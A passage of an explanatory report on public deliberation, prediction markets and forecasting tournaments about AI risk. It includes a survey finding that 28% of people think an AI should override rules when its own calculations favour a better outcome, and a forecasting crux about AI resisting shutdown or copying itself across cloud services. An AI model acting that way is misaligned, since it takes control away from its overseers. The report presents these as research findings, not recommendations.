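Transcripts from a third event, at which American students discussed political reform, climate and the economy, suggest that giving reasons influences opinions. Opinions in a group tended to move towards the side its members argued for, and more so when they backed their statements with examples and explanations. Whether an argument was new made no similar difference. People who said nothing on a topic also moved with their group, though less. Hearing reasons may therefore have some of the effect of taking part in a conversation,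 but this supports the case for the Habermas Machine only if its statements include participants' reasons. The event had no control group, and the groups that gave more reasons may have differed in other ways.

### A state law and AI agents

Stanford has since held deliberative polls on narrower questions. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss Colorado's AI law. Control groups of 273 and 67 people answered the surveys without joining the discussions. The law covered algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job, medical care or housing, so the poll concerned the risk of unfair treatment by AI, not of losing control of it.

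The Colorado sample is small for measuring a change of opinion. A simple comparison of its 52 participants with 67 controls has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations and would usually miss a much smaller one. The national sample could detect an effect about half that size. A finding of no significant change among Coloradans would be only weak evidence that their opinions stayed the same.

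The law also changed after the participants discussed it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that in May 2026, seven months after the poll, legislators passed a bill that repealed significant parts of the law and delayed it again. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the pressure on the state, which included a federal lawsuit and an executive order critical of such laws. The participants' views on particular provisions are therefore partly out of date, but their views on what people should be able to demand of an algorithm have probably lasted better.

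In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* lists six companies involved: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action first.

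That is a sensible position, but the public summaries give no before-and-after figures, so they don't show how much of this openness came from the deliberation. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents the support for safeguards as a main finding, but even before hearing from any expert, most people would probably have wanted a final say over their bank transfers.

### What a sponsor can influence

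AI companies have an interest in the public becoming more optimistic about AI, so their role in these events matters. Meta ran the 2023 forum with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and chose the four countries. An advisory committee vetted the briefings and supplied many of the experts. For the forum on agents, reviewers of the briefings included two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, and academics in India. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions. Stanford's web pages on the two forums describe the companies as partners without specifying who paid for what, and its page on the Colorado poll names no funder.

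Outside vetting is a safeguard against false or one-sided briefings, but it does less about the choice of questions. The guiding questions Meta lists for the agents forum are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A briefing could cover both in a balanced way without discussing whether companies should delay releasing more capable agents.

People may have become more optimistic because they learned more about AI. Vague fears may well fade when people find out what a chatbot does. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* quotes Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, as saying that the shift was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI and that it underscored "the value of informed discussion".

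But newcomers also changed their views most at the Harvard event in March, where they became more alarmed after listening mainly to Nate Soares. The two events asked different questions of very different audiences, and neither had a control group. Still, the simplest explanation for both results is that people who know little about AI respond to whatever material the organisers give them. If so, a rise in optimism is no better evidence of good reasoning than a rise in concern.

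Organisers could test whether a briefing's author affects participants' opinions by randomly giving some groups a briefing drafted by an AI company, others one drafted by its critics, and others one that the two sides wrote together, while keeping the discussion format the same. If the groups ended up with similar opinions, that would suggest sponsors had little influence through the briefing. Comparing these groups with people who read a briefing but didn't discuss it would show what the discussion adds.

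Governments could run deliberations themselves to avoid depending on companies. But Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

### Deliberation on catastrophic risk

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, has gathered opinions on a much larger scale. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of online consultation with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The main findings concern AI companions, children, jobs and trust in chatbots. For example, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Another round, which the organisation describes in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, was about how to share wealth created by AI.

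The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports the result closest to loss of control. In it, 28% of participants thought an AI should go against established rules or authorities when its own calculations pointed to a better outcome. Safety researchers would find this worrying, but the question mentions a better outcome and lets people assume the calculation is right. Some of the 28% might change their answer after hearing about reward hacking. The published figures record opinions at one point in time, so they don't show whether discussion changes anyone's mind.

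Public deliberation specifically about extinction or superintelligence still seems to be at the planning stage. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI*, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, was designing community assemblies in September 2026. A citizens' assembly resembles a deliberative poll, but its members usually meet for longer and write recommendations together.

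The most ambitious proposal would give an assembly a role in slowing AI down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, calls for a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but stops cooperating if they expect others to stop. A company or country would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead if it trusted its rivals. That trust requires a way to verify that rivals are keeping their word and a witness whom all sides believe.

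An assembly of ordinary people might be more believable than a panel chosen by the companies, but it could not do the verification itself, which takes technical experts with access to AI systems. The argument also depends on what governments want. If leaders in Washington or Beijing would rather win the race than slow down together, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance won't stop them. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

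*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests a more modest role for assemblies. It argues that they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and expertise. Under its proposal, officials would act in an emergency within limits that an assembly had set in advance.

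That division works less neatly for extinction than for most risks. An assembly could decide that a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, but that has no practical effect until somebody estimates the chance, and experts' estimates vary widely. Members would have to decide whose estimates to believe, which is partly a technical judgement. A useful assembly on superintelligence would therefore brief its members on why experts disagree, and measure what they learned as well as what they recommended.

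### What could work inside a social platform

Deliberative polls depend on conditions that a feed doesn't offer. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, pay people to attend, give them the same briefing and keep the conversation civil. Social media users choose what to read and leave when they get bored. Deliberation also doesn't guarantee less hostility. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarization, in which about as many papers found an increase in polarization as found a decrease. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cautions that the evidence for moderated discussion easing polarization came from face-to-face events. A comment thread with a few deliberative features resembles those events even less than a video call does.

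Polis would be the easiest of the three tools to add to a platform, because voting on a short statement takes little more effort than pressing "like". A Reddit community could run it under a long argument about an AI incident and put the statements that both camps accept at the top. If both sides agreed that the incident took place in a test and that the model disobeyed an instruction, they could spend their time discussing what the incident means. The results would describe only the people who voted, who might be the most committed members of each camp, so the platform should never present the results as public opinion. Polis would also need some protection against groups that coordinate their votes to keep a statement from reaching the top.

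Users of the Habermas Machine have to do more: write an opinion, read drafts and write a critique, which takes about a quarter of an hour per question. Tessler and colleagues argue that the system could in principle mediate among very large groups, but their experiment used small ones. A platform could avoid the extra effort by feeding the system existing comments, but the resulting statement would reflect whoever comments most, and nobody would have had the chance to object to it. The system might be more useful for a small dispute, such as one between two contributors who can't agree on the wording of a Community Note about an AI test.

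A platform could also hold the deliberation outside the feed and post only the results there. It would invite a random sample of its users, pay them to spend a weekend on a question such as whether companies should release AI agents that have misbehaved in tests, and show the outcome beside related popular posts. This solves the problems of sampling and briefing for the people who take part. Everyone else would see a conclusion without hearing the arguments, and may have no more reason to trust it than any other poll. To test whether this helps, researchers could show some users only the result, some the result with the strongest reasons on each side, and some neither. They could then ask all of them factual questions about the AI tests.

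## Prediction markets as a public signal about AI

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and onlookers can read the price as a probability. Traders with mistaken beliefs tend to lose money, whereas people who take part in deliberation produce recommendations and lose nothing if they are wrong.

### From a contract to a probability

Suppose traders in a prediction market can bet on whether an AI company will report a serious incident by the end of June. A "yes" share pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" share does the reverse. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects a "yes" share to pay 60 cents on average, so she expects to profit by buying at any lower price. Purchases like hers push the "yes" price up, and people who think it is too high push it down by buying "no" shares. If the "yes" price settles at 45 cents, onlookers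 read that as a 45% chance.

Some exchanges match traders directly. One person offers 55 cents for yes, another offers 45 cents for no, and the winner takes the dollar. Others use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the version on Manifold, a site with thousands of markets. The program holds a stock of both kinds of share and sets the price like this:

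Price of yes = no shares held ÷ (yes shares held + no shares held)

When the program holds 100 yes shares and 100 no shares, the price of yes is 0.50. If a trader spends 10 units of the site's currency on yes, the program adds 10 shares of each kind to its stock, then gives the trader enough yes shares to bring the product of the two stocks back to 100 × 100. The trader gets about 19 yes shares, the program keeps about 91 yes and 110 no, and the price rises to about 0.55. If the program had started with 1,000 of each, the same purchase would have raised the price only to about 0.505.

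Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, use real money, but Manifold's main markets use play money. Manifold users compete for leaderboard places, and users could also donate their winnings to charity when Rasooly and Rozzi studied the site. Its prices were still well calibrated and about as accurate as those of traditional prediction markets.

A prediction market's price gives more weight to the beliefs of traders with more money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a standard result that, under one common model of attitudes to risk, the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's money. If one trader with $9,000 believes 80% and nine traders with $1,000 each believe 20%, the price is 50%, although the unweighted average is 26%. Economists dispute how well such models describe real traders, but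 prediction markets have a good record on elections. Maresca cites a comparison with 964 polls from five US presidential elections, in which an academic market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

### Why the price of extinction means nothing

In a prediction market on human extinction, a "yes" share pays out only if everyone is dead, so no buyer could ever collect. Two traders who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 50% would both refuse to pay anything for the share, so its price stays near zero whatever they believe.

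A long wait for the payout would distort the price even if someone could collect. At 5% interest, a dollar promised for 2100 is worth about 2.7 cents today, because that much invested now would grow to a dollar by then. Maresca gives an example with a shorter wait. A trader who thinks a 50-cent share is worth 60 cents expects to gain 10 cents, whether the answer comes tomorrow or in five years. Over five years she would earn more from a bond paying 4%, so she does not make the trade that would help correct the price.

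This problem also pushes low prices up. If a yes share costs 3 cents, a trader who thinks that is too high has to buy a no share at 97 cents and wait, perhaps for decades, to earn 3 cents. A 3% price in a market on extinction decades from now could therefore reflect a few careless buyers and nobody willing to tie up money betting against them.

Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions. In Maresca's simulations with AI traders, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost when a question's resolution date moved from four days away to two years away. But a question that resolves in 2100 has a much longer horizon than two years, and interest does not benefit traders who will die before the contract pays.

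People have proposed several ways around this. The economist Robin Hanson suggested markets involving tickets to refuges, which would be valuable to survivors of a disaster. That might work for a nuclear winter, but less well for a hostile superintelligence that could reach the refuge. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that under such schemes, a person who correctly bets on a catastrophe still makes money only if it happens, and until then people who underestimate the risk keep winning. The post instead recommends markets on near misses, which are survivable and happen repeatedly, so both optimists and pessimists sometimes lose.

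Another approach is to bet on smaller disasters. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck created Manifold markets on different death tolls from AI, hoping to draw a curve like the one investors use for interest rates. A reader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. The blog Strange Loop Canon proposes something closer to insurance, in which buyers pay regular premiums and collect if a defined catastrophe occurs. Insurers would also need a precise definition of what counts, and a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt them would bring back the original problem.

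Play money lets people open markets even on questions that can never be settled in favour of an answer. *AI Doom Markets* describes one on Manifold about how AI would kill everyone, if it did. That market is really a poll, and its leading answer was a slow takeover of resources.

### The AI questions people do trade

Markets are better suited to questions about AI that have an answer within a year or two. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance that the company would be worth between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion when it went public, with $319,365 traded across all the ranges. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* listed a Polymarket price of 12%, with about $78,000 traded. In late April, traders put the chance of the United States enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 at 27%, according to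 the market tracker Struct.

Even the valuation market was less precise than its displayed probability of 65.5% suggests. That figure was the midpoint between 62.7% and 68.3%. Buying yes cost 68.3 cents and buying no cost 37.3 cents, so buying both cost $1.056 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

Prices also depend on how a contract is worded. The market on artificial general intelligence (AGI) pays if OpenAI announces that it has AGI, whether or not that is true. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a spring listing of a similar market, gave 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These probabilities combine forecasts of technical progress with forecasts of what OpenAI's executives will say.

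Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of AI markets on the big exchanges, with $25 million traded on questions about which company would have the best model. The author, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, considers these markets too poor to inform decisions. Kalshi's weekly contests, for example, use a ranking based on users' votes, and a week is too short to matter to a company choosing a supplier or a legislator writing a law. Markets on AI incidents could be more useful for judging AI risk, but they would need a trusted body to decide what had happened.

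### How odds get into feeds and the news

Most people who see these prices will never trade. In a poll of 1,000 likely US voters for the investment firm Paradigm, reported by Bashir (2026), 19% said they looked at market odds without betting.

News organisations now bring odds to a much larger audience. CNN and CNBC made deals with Kalshi in December 2025, and by July CNN had run at least 115 segments featuring Kalshi's odds, according to *How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026). Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has a deal with Polymarket. CBS joined them this autumn, showing odds from Kalshi, its sponsor, beside its own polls before the midterms, according to *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026).

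Odds about AI also spread from social media into the news. On October 10, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. That day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the post and told investors that the number was too high to ignore because traders had real money at risk. The article didn't mention how much money was at risk or what the contract counted as a pause.

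*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines which market prices journalists quote. It links 173.7 million trades to 6,990 articles from 2024 and 2025, and looks for price moves of at least five points that came with a burst of buying or selling on one side. In the days after such a move, journalists quoted that market's odds about 33% more often than usual. News about the event could have caused both the trading and the articles, so this doesn't show that traders can get coverage by moving prices. A market's existing prominence predicted citations much better than the size of the move did.

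The two researchers also divided the cost of moving a price five points by the share of such moves that journalists cited. If a move costs $10,000 and journalists cite one in a hundred, each cited move costs $1 million on average. Their estimates ranged from about $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and famous markets, because journalists seldom quote markets that are cheap to move. That would be a small sum to an AI company worth over a trillion dollars. The estimate also covers only news articles, while an exchange can itself post an obscure AI market's odds on X.

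### What viewers make of a percentage

In January, CNN cited a Kalshi market that put the chance of President Trump acquiring part of Greenland at 43%. Rupar and Legum report that one presenter called this "a pretty high chance" and another "a very high chance", though the figure meant traders thought he probably wouldn't. In CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), the election analyst Nathaniel Rakich describes a similar habit among readers, who round 70% up to 100%.

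People who use the exchanges get confused too. In *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty*, Sah, Markant and colleagues (2026) analysed how people discussed 360 posts with charts from a Reddit community about Kalshi. Users mixed up probabilities, prices and payouts. Some expected the percentages for competing outcomes to add up to 100, but each percentage may be the price of the latest trade or the midpoint between buy and sell offers. One user complained that the screen showed 42%, the last price, beside a cash value calculated from a different price.

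This was a qualitative study of people who chose to post, so it can't show how common the mistakes are. Viewers who have never traded may make different mistakes. They are less likely to worry about payouts or to ask whether anyone is trading. In a Scripps News survey of 2,000 Americans, 57% said they were not very or not at all familiar with prediction markets. Ibrahim and Zaki measured what journalists quoted, not what readers believed afterwards.

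A useful experiment would show people the same AI question with no odds, with the odds alone, or with the odds plus the amount traded and the contract's rules. Researchers could ask people how likely they thought the event was and what they thought the odds meant. If the extra details made people less willing to rely on a price set by a few small bets, that would be an improvement even if their forecasts didn't change.

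### Five weeks of betting on the climate

The best evidence on whether betting changes people's attitudes comes from a study of climate prediction markets. In *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and Maciver (2023) gave Americans $20 each to bet on events such as monthly temperatures and floods, and surveyed them before and after.

The first study, in autumn 2018, had 143 participants, about half of them climate sceptics. The researchers randomly assigned 70 people to trade with one another for two months, while a control group of 73 only answered the surveys. Trading had no overall effect on concern about climate change. Concern rose among traders who won more and fell among those who lost more, but this was an exploratory result in a small sample.

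The second study, in summer 2022, was larger and had a better control group. For 35 days, 356 people received a daily question about the climate and 308 received one about sports or entertainment, so both groups experienced betting, winning and losing. Compared with the control group, the climate group was 0.08 SD more concerned about climate change and 0.09 SD more supportive of action on it. Both effects are very small. Knowledge rose by a moderate 0.52 SD, or about 1.6 more correct answers out of 20.

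The gain in knowledge is impressive compared with the results from re-ranked feeds, where even adding reliable news didn't help. But in the second study, people placed bets without anyone having to take the other side, so it wasn't really a market and provides little evidence about the influence of a market price. The site also showed a graph of past data with each climate question, while the control group saw nothing about the climate. Adding a third group that studied the graphs without betting would test whether money made any difference.

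Cerf and colleagues hoped that betting would work by making people lose money on false beliefs, but their results give some reason to doubt that it did. They set the first thresholds badly, so nearly all of those bets paid the sceptical side, yet this did not change the effect on concern about the climate. The effect also did not depend on how much people won. Daily attention to the climate over five weeks seems a more likely explanation.

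The researchers analysed only the 664 of 1,005 recruits who had placed at least 15 bets and spent at least $10, so the results describe people willing to keep betting. No later survey tested whether the effects lasted.

Applying this to AI is harder still, because experts disagree about how much concern is justified. Scientists agree that human activity is warming the climate, so the researchers could treat more concern among sceptics as progress. New climate measurements are also available every day, though Cerf and colleagues admit that some of their questions were really about the weather. Daily bets on AI could have the same fault. Someone who spends five weeks betting on benchmark scores may learn a lot about benchmarks without learning anything about whether researchers can control the models.

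### Gamblers, insiders and manipulators

Critics of prediction markets say most of the trading is gambling. Asterisk estimates that sports make up roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. New York City is investigating the exchanges' marketing, and CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* reports allegations that they target young adults. Defenders hope that people who come to bet on sports will start trading on serious questions too, but so far they mostly haven't. Asterisk found that monthly trading on potentially useful markets peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026.

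In Asterisk's data, markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but there was no detectable difference for shorter markets. Prices can also be slow to react to news when there is little trading. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices during sports games moved in the right direction after an important event, but not far enough when few people were trading.

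A frightening event may push a prediction market's estimate too high. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May, Polymarket traders put the chance of a declared pandemic this year at 19%. The estimate had fallen to 5% by the time Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* appeared in June, and an infectious-disease researcher called the real chance "very, very low". An AI incident could cause a similar jump, which would reflect alarm more than danger.

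Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether prediction markets can be manipulated by randomly assigning 817 Manifold markets to receive a bet that raised the price by five points, a bet that lowered it by five points, or no bet. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars had similar results. This contradicts the common claim that traders quickly correct a manipulated price. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders and in those with a matching question on another site, so the claim may hold for a presidential election, but it is less convincing for an AI market with $78,000 traded in total.

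Insiders are a harder case because they can make a price more accurate. Bets on María Corina Machado surged hours before she won last year's Nobel Peace Prize, giving anyone watching the odds an early and correct signal. Norwegian officials investigated the surge. Bets by employees of AI companies could provide similar signals about unreleased models or hidden incidents. But ordinary traders may leave a market if they keep losing to insiders, and an engineer who had bet on a safety incident would profit from letting one happen.

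CJR argues that readers can check a poll's sample and methods, but nobody can audit why a market has the price it has. This is only partly true of Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain. Ibrahim and Zaki used these records to trace the money, but the records don't identify traders or explain their reasons. From January 29, 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. This should help US regulators catch insiders, but it won't help someone interpret a percentage they see on X.

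The news organisations that could explain the odds have a conflict of interest. Kalshi pays CNBC for bringing in customers, and CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi. Rupar and Legum found at least 22 cases in which CNBC wrote about Kalshi without disclosing these ties.

On December 4, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, approved a rule on which contracts are against the public interest. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no details of the rule's provisions. Real-money markets on deaths caused by AI would be an obvious test of such a rule, since they would let people profit from a disaster. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by paying people for accuracy, with no one needing to take the other side of a bet.

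## Forecasting tournaments and structured disagreement about AI risk

A forecasting tournament needs a rule that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

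The rule gives people a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance. If she says so, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. It worsens to 0.25 if she says 50% to sound more alarming, and to 0.20 if she rounds down to zero.

### Scoring forecasts about a famous maths problem

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recent example, and forum users helped correct its 2025 report. In August and September 2025, its organisers asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute set a $1 million prize for each of these seven mathematics problems, six of which were unsolved at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

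On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified the proof.

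| Deadline | Experts' forecast | Brier score if the proof counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |

Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave similar answers, and so did the public. The experts differed far more among themselves. A quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, which scores 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less, which scores 0.81 or worse.

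A score of 0.64 doesn't prove that 20% was a bad forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But LEAP also collected written reasons, and some of those now look weak. Many people with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That record turned out to be a poor guide once AI could do the mathematics. Others thought current AI could apply known techniques but not do creative mathematics.

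The scores are also provisional. Under the rules in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the answer is "no" unless there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, a "yes" also requires most of a panel of five mathematicians to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably essential.

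In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluations. If the institute has not reported a solution by the end of 2027, the 10% forecast for that year will score 0.01 instead of 0.81, even though the proof will be more than a year old.

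Brier scores work badly for forecasts of extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and if it didn't, very different forecasts would get nearly the same score. For example, the scores for a 1% forecast and a 0.1% forecast would differ by only about 0.0001, although the first is ten times as high. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

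### Rewards for changing an opponent's mind

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because organisers can't score a forecast for 2100 until then but can tell within weeks whether an argument has changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation.

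The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the incentives.

Failing to agree doesn't show that either side reasoned badly. Accuracy is a better test, and by mid-2025 the institute could check the forecasts on 38 of the questions.

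In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 SD apart, a statistically insignificant difference. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 SD below the median participant.

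Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
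| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

These errors are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, because general progress in language models improved results on all the tests. Someone who missed that trend would have been wrong about every test.

Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did.

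Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about 1 SD more accurate than individual forecasts. It didn't outperform the trend rule, though there was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change.

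The institute found no significant relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term estimates. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants did not have a distinctive view of extinction. More evidence will come in 2030, when more questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

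### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute then studied why people disagreed about AI risk in particular. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views investigate their disagreement together.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants. The concerned participants were subject experts, and the skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

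Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

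Part of the small narrowing came from events outside the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also searched for cruxes, in this case questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. To measure how useful a question is, a person states how likely a "yes" is and what they would believe after each answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with these figures:

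| Participant | Estimate now | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptical | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to the current one. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A question is worth more if its answers would move the person's estimate further from where it is now.

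One way to express its worth as a single number is to use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The concerned participant's estimate of 25% has an entropy of 0.811. That entropy would fall to an average of 0.769 across the two possible answers, a drop of 0.042. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.811, so this question is worth about 5% of a perfect answer. For the skeptic, the figure is about 9%. At least half the participants in each group had a question worth at least 5 to 10% of a perfect answer, which is useful but far from decisive.

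A question can be informative to both people without bringing their views closer together. In the example, "yes" would make the concerned participant less worried and the skeptic more worried, shrinking the gap from 24 points to about 3, but "no" would widen it to about 29. If both are right that "yes" has a 20% chance, the average gap afterwards is still 24 points. They can usually expect a smaller gap only if they disagree about the likely answer, so that the result will surprise one of them.

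The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether a group that tests AI systems would find before 2030 that the systems could act autonomously in dangerous ways, including by resisting shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to reduce a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even this question was hard to word, and one reader couldn't tell whether an AI would count as resisting shutdown if it copied itself between ordinary cloud services, or only if it broke into secure computing clusters.

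Both groups also found the question of whether their peers would change their minds by 2030 highly informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because a trusted person's change of mind signals new evidence than because people want to fit in, but they could not separate the two explanations.

### Why the discussion changed so little

The groups disagreed more about the long term than about the next few years. They differed on when AI would far exceed human abilities, whether it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. Misunderstanding is not a very good explanation either, because participants could summarise the other side's arguments well.

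The two groups approached those questions with different assumptions. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which skeptics doubted were very useful for forecasting.

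The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including very low well-being or a major fall in population. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so people with very different estimates may still support similar precautions.

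The way Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants limits what the study can show. They selected people who strongly disagreed, who may be unusually hard to persuade. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts, so those experts' 20% forecast doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general.

### What a larger panel expects

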